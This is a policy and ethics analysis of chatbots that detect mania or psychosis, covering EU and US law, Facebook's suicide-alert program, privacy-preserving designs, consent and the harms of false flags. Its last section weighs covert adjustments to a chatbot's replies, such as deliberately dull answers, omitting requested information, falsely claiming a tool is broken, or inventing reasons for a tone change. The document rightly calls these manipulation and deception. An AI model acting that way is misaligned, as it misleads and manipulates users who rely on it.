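The AI Act, the EU's law on AI, classifies emotion recognition as high-risk only if the system infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or gait. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish how people type from what they type. The table applies the draft's reasoning to possible mania detectors.

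| What the detector uses | Biometric data? | Likely status under the biometric rules |
|---|---|---|
| Words the user types | No | Not high-risk |
| Message times and session lengths | Probably not | Probably not high-risk |
| Typing rhythm | Yes | High-risk |
| Pitch and pace of the voice | Yes | High-risk |

It is debatable whether mania counts as an emotion. The draft's broad interpretation of emotions includes excitement, but under the draft, identifying whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition. The question probably doesn't matter for a detector that uses voice or typing rhythm, because the Act separately covers systems that sort people by health information inferred from biometric data. One of the draft's examples is a system that looks for early signs of disease in how patients walk.

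The biometric rules are stricter for a detector that measures the pauses between keystrokes than for one that reads every private message, although the messages reveal far more. The rules also depend on what a company infers from the keystrokes. For example, under the draft, estimating age from typing is not high-risk, because age is not a protected category of sensitive data.

As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, neither human review nor a disclaimer in the terms of service stops a system from being high-risk. Showing the result only to the user doesn't either, since the draft covers a smartwatch that tells its wearer their mood. An employer that gave staff a voice chatbot that inferred their emotions would break the law unless it did so for medical or safety reasons.

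The guidelines are only a draft and would not bind courts. Most duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. For uses such as emotion recognition, they start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. But companies have had to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them since 2 August 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Therapy chatbots are among the issues the Commission plans to monitor for possible changes to the Act.

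### When a detector becomes a medical device

Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended to diagnose, monitor or predict disease, among other purposes. A feature advertised as predicting manic relapse would almost certainly be a medical device, while a general reminder to take a break would not be one.

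Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it. Under the AI Act, a medical device that needs such an assessment is also high-risk, and the duties for high-risk devices apply from August 2028. A detector that uses only typed words could therefore avoid the biometric rules but still be high-risk as a medical device.

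US medical device law covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Whether the law applies to software that measures overnight use could therefore depend on what the software tells users. "You've been chatting for four hours. Time for a break?" would probably fall outside device law, while "Your recent activity suggests mania" would probably fall within it.

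*Issue #006* (2026) of Inflection Weekly, a newsletter on mental health technology, states that the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorized any generative AI device for mental health by June 2026. This is weak evidence of how the agency would treat a mania detector, which could be a simple statistical model rather than generative AI.

Because the device rules depend so much on intended use, companies have a reason to describe their detectors vaguely. A company that says it looks for "signs of distress" may avoid those rules, including the duty to show that its detector works. However, regulators can consider more than the company's description, and a vague description becomes less plausible the more specifically a system targets mania.

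### US state laws

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers health care providers, health insurers and companies that handle data for them. It generally doesn't cover a chatbot that someone uses at home, so state law matters more.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health information that a company infers from non-health data with algorithms or machine learning, and it counts inferring this information as collecting it. A company needs consent to collect such data unless collecting it is necessary for a service the person requested. The argument that safety monitoring is part of a chatbot's service seems weak, since a chatbot can work without a mania detector. Sharing the data generally requires separate consent, and selling it requires a signed authorization. Nevada has a similar law.

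Laws on companion chatbots, which are designed or able to act as a friend or partner, sometimes require detection:

| Law | Suicide or self-harm | Mania or psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer them to crisis services | Not mentioned |
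| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | The operator must have a protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services | Not mentioned |

Operators can't refer users under California's law without recognizing what those users have said, although the law doesn't explicitly require them to build a detector. From July 2027, operators must also report each year, without identifying users, how many referrals they made and how they detect suicidal thoughts.

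Both laws require a response to suicidal thoughts but not to mania or psychosis. Legislators may have had good reason for this limit. People often state suicidal thoughts outright, and a helpline number does little harm to someone who sees it by mistake. A requirement to respond to mania could also lead companies to build unvalidated detectors.

Other states restrict the use of such information. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots limits the sale and sharing of users' health information and messages. Illinois banned AI therapy the same year and prohibited licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. Such laws are still rare. Inflection Weekly describes a review of nearly 800 AI bills introduced in US states between January 2022 and May 2025, of which 28 mentioned mental health and three became law.

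### Facebook's suicide-risk detection

Facebook introduced its AI suicide-prevention program in March 2017, long before chatbots became popular. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the software scanned nearly every post in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, except in the EU. Gizmodo notes that it also covered live video.

Facebook's clues included questions such as "Are you ok?" and "Can I help?", according to Fortune (2017). Facebook was therefore relying partly on the judgment of friends who had already noticed something wrong. A chatbot provider can't rely on friends in this way, because nobody else takes part in a private chat.

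When the software flagged a post, it alerted specially trained staff. Facebook could then suggest a helpline to the user or the user's friends, and staff sometimes called local authorities. In November 2017 the company said that first responders had checked on people more than 100 times in the past month. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company had helped responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. These figures don't show how many of those people were in danger, how many others the software missed or whether police visits harmed anyone.

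Accounts differ on why Facebook did not offer its suicide alert tool in the EU. Becker's Hospital Review attributes the decision to the GDPR. A lawyer told VICE News that Facebook would need the express consent of every user. When asked directly, Facebook cited local sensitivity around suicide and did not mention the GDPR, according to WIRED's *Facebook's suicide alert tool isn't coming to the EU*. Both explanations could be true, since Facebook had little reason to say publicly that its tool might be illegal.

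Mental Health Today's *Facebook 'robot' moderators deployed on suicide watch* objected that users could not opt out of Facebook's suicide monitoring program. According to The London Economic, the psychiatrist John Torous and other critics argued that the program amounted to medical research and should follow the same rules, which normally require informed consent and independent ethical review. Following those rules would probably also have produced better evidence on whether the program worked.

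Facebook (2018) argued that people in distress benefit from hearing from those who care about them, and that a social network is well placed to connect them. Its security chief, Alex Stamos, said that because malicious uses of AI would always be a risk, the use of data should be weighed against its benefits. Techdirt's *Unintended Consequences Of EU's New Internet Privacy Rules* (2018) criticized the law for keeping a suicide-prevention tool away from Europeans. This objection is serious because blocking a tool that works can harm people, but nobody outside Facebook could tell whether this one worked.

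Facebook later added a note that its algorithms are not intended to diagnose or treat any condition. Such wording would help keep a product outside medical device law.

### Designs that expose less

A provider could limit what a detector reveals in several ways. Nobody has measured how much each would reduce accuracy for chatbots, so the last column gives likely effects.

| Design | What it protects | What it still exposes | Accuracy it gives up |
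|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | The words of the conversation | Sleep and work patterns, and the score | Delusional content, and remarks such as "I feel great on two hours' sleep" |
| Scoring on the user's device | The score, from the company and its staff | Messages on the company's servers; the score, to anyone with access to the device | Use on other devices, and the power of larger models |
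| Scores deleted after each session | Any long-term psychiatric record | The current conversation | The personal baseline and changes over several nights |
| No human access | Private messages, from reviewers | Whatever the software stores | A person's ability to correct errors |
| Separation from advertising and training | The score, from advertisers and future models | The score within the safety system | Nothing for advertising; for training, the chance to improve the detector |

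Metadata sounds harmless, but if a provider uses it to infer mania, the result is as sensitive as one drawn from words.

On-device scoring works best for people who use only one device. If someone chats on a laptop by day and a phone by night, neither device records the full pattern unless they share data. But with the user's permission, a phone could combine chat times with sleep data from a watch, and its scores might then be more accurate than those from the company's servers.

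Excluding human reviewers also has a drawback, because they could catch some of the false alarms. A provider could still have people check the detector's accuracy on conversations from consenting volunteers.

It is hard to keep risk scores from influencing model training. If a high score makes the chatbot's replies more cautious, a company that later trains a model on those conversations would be using the score indirectly, even if it left the score itself out of the training data.

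### Personal baselines and short retention

*Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* recommends monitoring each person for longer, but also collecting as little data as possible to protect privacy. A chatbot provider would find it hard to do both. If a baseline requires 28 days when the user is well, and a manic prodrome lasts 7 to 30 days, the provider needs at least 35 to 58 days of data. If it could keep only 30 days, the baseline could consist almost entirely of the prodrome, and the detector would treat the early illness as normal.

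It could reduce the conflict by keeping a summary instead of the raw records. To calculate a mean and standard deviation, a program needs only the number of days so far (n), the current mean (m) and a running total of squared deviations (S). When a new value x arrives, it updates them as follows:

1. Add 1 to n.
2. Calculate the new mean: m(new) = m(old) + (x − m(old))/n.
3. Calculate the new total: S(new) = S(old) + (x − m(old))(x − m(new)).
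4. Delete x.

The standard deviation is √(S/(n − 1)). Suppose someone chats overnight for 0, 30 and 0 minutes on three nights. After each night, the mean is 0, 15 and 10, and S is 0, 450 and 600. The standard deviation is √(600/2), or about 17 minutes, the same as if the program had kept all three values. A control chart of the kind described earlier would need one more number, its running average.

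A thief who stole these four numbers could not tell which nights the person had been awake. But the numbers would still be personal data, and a provider could still use them to infer a mental state. Deleting the raw records also prevents the provider from correcting mistakes later. If it found that the longest gap in use each day was a better measure than overnight minutes, it would have to restart every baseline. If it learned that a user had been hypomanic during the second week, it could not remove that week from the average.

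First episodes are the hardest case, because early symptoms of psychosis can appear a year and a half before the illness begins. To compare a user's current usage with their usage before any change, a provider would have to keep at least a summary of it for about nineteen months. It would have to do this for every user, because it can't know in advance who will become ill.

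## Consent, autonomy and the harm of being flagged

People who have lived with psychosis or bipolar disorder disagree about whether anyone should monitor them for signs of an episode. Most of the evidence on their views concerns phones and wearables, not chatbots.

### What patients accept and refuse

*Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse* (Eisner, Ball and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 58 people with psychosis from UK mental health services about a planned system that would use phone and wearable data to predict relapse. Forty-three acknowledged privacy concerns, but 25 had few worries of their own. Seven reacted very strongly, and one of them compared the system to wearing a wire.

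People objected most often to location tracking. Twenty were uneasy about it, including some who accepted the rest of the system. Some thought it would make them paranoid, and others did not want clinicians to find out about visits to a pub, a drug dealer or a lover. But half of those who commented on how precise the tracking should be wanted the system to record their exact location, because it could help someone find them in an emergency. People were generally more willing to share sleep and heart rate data than location.

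A chatbot provider doesn't need location data to look for mania, but its users might have similar objections to being monitored. Much of the objection to location data was about what it reveals, and private messages can reveal a drug habit or an affair more directly. Timestamps reveal less, although some participants were embarrassed about their irregular sleep.

Astill Wright, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Utility, Safety, and Ethical Use of a Passive Mood-Tracking App*, held three focus groups with 17 people with bipolar disorder. Most wanted to use an app to manage the illness themselves, for example by cutting back on commitments when their mood rose. Many also wanted a safety net for times when they could no longer judge their own mood. The table compares their views on alerts with those of the 58 people with psychosis in *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based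 Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*.

| Who would see an alert | People with psychosis | People with bipolar disorder |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Many welcomed a nudge; some feared it would make them panic | Some wanted a warning that they might be unwell |
| Clinicians | More were willing than unwilling, and most wanted a call to check how they were | Many objected to sharing in real time; most would share later |
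| Family or friends | Only with consent and a good relationship | Some wanted to choose one or two people; others wanted nobody |

Nearly everyone with psychosis agreed that monitoring should be voluntary and that refusing it should not affect their care.

These samples may overstate acceptance. Everyone in the focus groups was already interested in mood tracking, and neither group had used the system they were discussing. In the Danish study *Smartphone-based activity measurements in patients with newly diagnosed bipolar disorder*, concern about surveillance was one of the main reasons people did not take part. *Smartphones in mental health* describes a Swiss study in which half of 126 adults with depression uninstalled a monitoring app within two weeks.

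*Dropout, Attrition, Adherence, and Compliance in Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2026) pooled 77 studies of people with depression or bipolar disorder. About 28% of participants dropped out, and adherence averaged about 64%. The paper prints these figures as 0.28% and 0.64%, but they are evidently proportions. Dropout did not differ significantly between passive and active monitoring. This may mean effort is not the only reason people stop, although the studies varied too much to be sure.

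### Views on chatbots that detect a crisis

The closest evidence on chatbots is *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 202 US adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. On a five-point scale of importance, participants rated crisis detection 4.16 on average. They rated transparency about the limits of privacy slightly higher, at 4.34, and honesty about uncertainty highest, at 4.46.

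Participants also ranked six possible replies to a message about suicide. Immediately connecting the user to a human ranked first for 21.8% of participants and last for 24.8%. The researchers calculated how much each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff over continued conversation, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts and +0.07 among those with at least two markers of risk.

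The people most likely to need a handoff were the least enthusiastic about it. But their score was near zero, which indicates no overall preference rather than a refusal of help. The survey covered what people disclose about suicide in a conversation, rather than usage patterns that might indicate mania or psychosis. People might object more to a system that inferred something they had never said.

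A poll by Iris Telehealth, summarized in Particle.news' *As AI Counseling Spreads, New Survey Shows Public Wants Humans in Charge*, found that 73% of respondents wanted human providers to make the final decision in mental health emergencies flagged by AI. When asked what should happen after a flag, 28% preferred alerting a contact chosen in advance. Iris provides remote mental health care, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that people want human providers to decide.

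### Acting early or leaving people alone

People in a manic episode may refuse help because they feel better than ever, then spend years repaying the debts they ran up. By the time the problem is obvious to others, the person may be impossible to persuade. Waiting for consent therefore carries its own risk, because the person will have to live with decisions made in a temporary state of mind. Interfering with a choice that someone is not really able to make, which philosophers call soft paternalism, is easier to defend than overriding the values of a person who can decide for themselves. Some patients also ask for it. The focus group members who wanted a safety net wanted help when they might be least able to see that they needed it.

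Opponents accept all this but argue that a company can't tell who has lost insight. A well person who is flagged would say "I'm fine," but so would many people in a manic episode. If the company treats that denial as further evidence of illness, users have no way to contradict the detector. Illness also doesn't necessarily make someone unable to decide. Someone with mild hypomania may be capable of choosing to stay up and write songs. Plenty of well people make terrible decisions, so if poor judgment were enough to justify intervening, a company could supervise almost anyone.

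A flagged user's denial is weak evidence that they are well. Suppose 75% of people in an episode and 99% of well people would say they were fine. If a flagged user has a 25% chance of being in an episode, as in the earlier example of enrolled patients, a denial lowers that chance to about 20%. The chatbot could still reasonably express concern, but it should not count the denial against the user.

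The argument for acting early is stronger when people have said, while well, what they would want. Otherwise the argument for restraint is stronger, because most flags would be wrong and the company would not know the person's wishes. The type of response also matters, because even a repeated recommendation to seek care leaves the decision with the user, unlike calling a relative. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues for giving users more control, but also says that a chatbot should recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user pushes back.

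### Advance agreements

In an advance agreement, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, a person decides while well what should happen if they become ill. The name comes from the hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while he listened to the Sirens. Psychiatric advance directives similarly record the treatment a patient would want in a crisis. Eisner and colleagues suggest asking patients in advance whether monitoring should continue if they lose the capacity to consent. Members of the bipolar focus groups wanted to write crisis plans while well and have the app show them the plans when they were ill.

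For a chatbot, such an agreement could work as follows:

1. **Signals.** The user lists their own warning signs, such as writing after 3 a.m. on four nights out of five while planning a new business.
2. **Responses.** The chatbot first shows the user a note they wrote to themselves and asks about sleep. If the signs continue for two more days, the company messages a contact.
3. **Contact.** The user chooses someone, who has to accept. They agree on what the message will say.
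4. **Revocation.** The user can turn the system off at any time and decides in advance what should happen if they do so while the signs are present.
5. **Renewal.** The company regularly asks whether the user still wants the agreement.

Someone who has had several episodes may know warning signs that a general detector would miss. A note they wrote themselves might also persuade them more than a company's warning, but researchers would need to test this.

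The people Eisner and colleagues interviewed most often preferred to renew consent monthly. If the company asked every 30 days, a hypomanic period of average length (10.7 days in the Canadian ring study) would have about a 36% chance of including a renewal request. The company would need to specify in the agreement what happens if the user refuses or doesn't answer.

The company also can't verify that the user was well when they made the agreement. Someone who was already hypomanic might choose a person they had met the day before as their contact. Asking the user to confirm the choice two weeks later would catch some of these mistakes.

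### When someone revokes during an episode

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder makes a monitoring agreement with a chatbot company in March and names her sister as the contact. In June, she writes to the chatbot all night, four nights in a row. At 4 a.m. on the fifth night, she turns the monitoring off and writes that the company is spying on her. Under her agreement, the company should not assume she is well if she does this.

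The company could stop monitoring and tell nobody. This would respect what she wants now, but it would make the agreement useless when she needs it most. The company could instead keep monitoring her, as she asked in March. But if the app said that monitoring was off, the company would be deceiving her and her suspicion would be correct. Continuing to monitor her might also be illegal in the EU, where people can withdraw consent at any time.

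A third option is for the company to stop monitoring immediately and send her sister one message saying that she has turned it off. The message would still override her present wish, but the company would send it only if she had specifically agreed to this beforehand, and would tell her about it when she pressed the button.

An invented example shows how much turning off monitoring might reveal. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 enrolled users are in an episode, and that in a given month 20% of them and 3% of the others turn monitoring off. That would be about 10 ill people and 29 well people, so only about a quarter of those who turned it off would be ill. If a detector with a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 88% had also flagged the person, the chance of illness would rise to about 69%, assuming that flags and turning off monitoring are independent among both ill and well users. The company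 would have more reason to send the agreed message if the warning signs were present, but about three in ten of these users would still be well. They might have started a night job or become tired of the app.

The third option could be dangerous if the contact was abusive, a risk that one focus group member raised about sharing mood data with a partner. Users should therefore be able to remove a contact without the company telling that person. Some people would then remove a contact during an episode and lose the protection they had asked for. This seems better than alerting an abuser, because the company cannot reliably tell the two situations apart.

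### What a wrong flag can do

Most evidence on the harms of wrong flags comes from individual cases, other kinds of monitoring or people's predictions about imagined systems. None of it measures how often a wrong mania or psychosis flag harms a chatbot user.

| Possible harm | Closest evidence | What researchers would need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Police contact | An arrest after Anthropic reported threats of violence | How often companies report people who pose no danger |
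| Unwanted hospital care | One patient's account of a relative's false alarm | Admissions that follow a wrong flag |
| Lost access | Adults whom ChatGPT's age prediction treated as minors | What wrongly flagged users can no longer do |
| Less candor | Users who choose temporary chats | Whether people disclose less after learning about monitoring |
| Stronger paranoia | Patients' predictions | Symptoms in people who receive a notice and people who don't |
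| Stress that leads to relapse | Patients' predictions | Relapse after true and false alerts |
| Stigma | Patients' fears of blame and of errors on their record | How clinicians, relatives and employers treat flagged people |

*Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* describes a participant's account of a false alarm. The participant's mother misread the situation and called the care team without speaking to the participant first. Three staff arrived, ready to detain the participant, and the mother had to write to the hospital before it would let the participant leave. The mother knew the participant well and was still wrong, so a company with only a user's messages to go on could presumably make the same mistake.

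The arrest took place in Florida in September 2026. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a woman told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun, and that Anthropic contacted the authorities. In an earlier case, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

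Neither case involved a flag for psychosis, but cases like the second could push companies to report more people, because failing to report a killer makes headlines. People reported by mistake may never learn why the police came. Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from six US AI companies and found that none of the companies disclosed which facts would lead to a report or whether users would find out afterward.

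Monitoring could also make people less candid. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) found that some people who discussed their mental health with chatbots protected their privacy by using temporary chats or a service that required no account. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% of participants said they turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One had a husband with Alzheimer's and nobody to look after him if she went into the hospital. If a chatbot could also alert others, these people might stop confiding in it. The detector would then lose both their messages and their personal baselines.

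A notice could also confirm a paranoid user's belief that they are being watched. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 35 of the 102 cases with delusions involved beliefs about persecution. A correct flag could cause this harm as easily as a wrong one, so a more accurate detector would not solve the problem.

### Who would get more false alarms

Some groups would probably get false alarms more often than others. The triggers in the table are plausible, but researchers would need to measure each group's false alarm rate.

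| Group | Possible trigger | Whether a personal baseline would help |
|---|---|---|
| Shift workers | Messages through the night | Yes, if their shifts are regular |
| Religious speakers | Talk of prophecy, a divine calling or hearing God | Less during a conversion or a festival |
| Second-language writers | Simple clauses, unusual links between sentences | Yes, unless they switch languages |
| Novelists | Paranoid narrators, long sessions | Not at the start of a new book |
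| Neurodivergent users, such as people with autism or ADHD | Intense focus on one subject, irregular hours, sudden changes of topic | Less when a new interest begins |

Religious language shows why message content alone is not enough to identify a delusion. Religious themes appeared in 17.6% of the delusion cases in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, so a detector trained on such cases might learn to treat them as a warning sign. But clinicians generally don't call a belief a delusion if the person's religious community shares it, and a chatbot company usually doesn't know what that community believes.

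A detector could also misread people who seek help at night as manic. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) studied people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and 32% of those surveyed had no access to a professional or peer at the time. If a detector flagged someone in that position and the chatbot suggested logging off, they could lose the only support available until morning.

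A high overall specificity can hide this unfairness. Suppose that 5% of a million users work nights, and that a detector wrongly flags 10% of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. It would raise 5,000 false alarms among night workers and 4,750 among the other 950,000 users. The company could truthfully report a specificity of 99%, even though night workers received more than half of the false alarms.

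Raising the cutoff for night workers would reduce false alarms among them, but the detector would also miss more of the night workers who were ill. The company would also have to know who worked nights. A similar correction for religious or neurodivergent users would require even more sensitive information. The company could instead test the detector on volunteers from each group and drop any signal that produced very unequal results.

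### Silent or open adjustment

A company could respond to a flag by changing the chatbot's replies without telling the user, and may base the change on months of records that the user doesn't know about. This differs from ordinary tact. A friend who sees that someone has barely slept may respond coolly to their plan to quit their job, without saying they have assessed the person's mental state. But the friend relies on what the person has shown them and can explain their reaction if asked.

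Manipulation bypasses a person's judgment, so it often fails once the person knows what is happening. The two tests in the table are therefore whether each adjustment would still work if the user knew the reason for it, and whether it would be a good reply to someone who was well.

| Adjustment | Good reply to a well user? | Works if the user knows why? | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point out the weakest step in a grand theory | Yes | Yes | Tact |
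| Ask once about sleep | Usually | Yes | Tact |
| Give dull answers so that the user logs off | No | Probably not | Manipulation |
| Leave out loans from a list the user asked for | No | Probably not | Manipulation |
| Pretend that the email tool is broken | No | No | Deception |

Changing a chatbot's replies without telling the user is easiest to defend when the new replies would suit every user, flagged or not, as tactful ones would. If only a flag can justify a change, such as limiting a feature, the user has a much stronger claim to be told, because the flag may be a mistake that they need to correct. For example, a novelist who was wrongly flagged might find that the chatbot had started making their villains harmless, without knowing that a flag was the reason.

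Telling the user each time could also do harm, by frightening someone who is paranoid or insulting someone who is well. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how chatbots handle earlier mental health disclosures, warns that returning to a sensitive experience may be unwelcome and could undermine a user's autonomy. For example, a user who mentioned a manic episode in March might not want the chatbot to bring it up while they plan a holiday in June.

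A reasonable compromise for mild changes would be to explain the practice to all users in advance, let them see and delete any stored score, and answer honestly when they ask. A paragraph in the terms of service would not be enough. According to *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), many users wrongly believe that laws such as HIPAA protect their conversations with chatbots.

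Honest answers also depend on how the company builds the system. If a separate program detects the risk and sends the chatbot only an instruction to be more cautious, the chatbot has no access to the reason. When a user asks why its tone has changed, it may make up an explanation or wrongly deny the change. To prevent this, the company would have to include the reason with the instruction.
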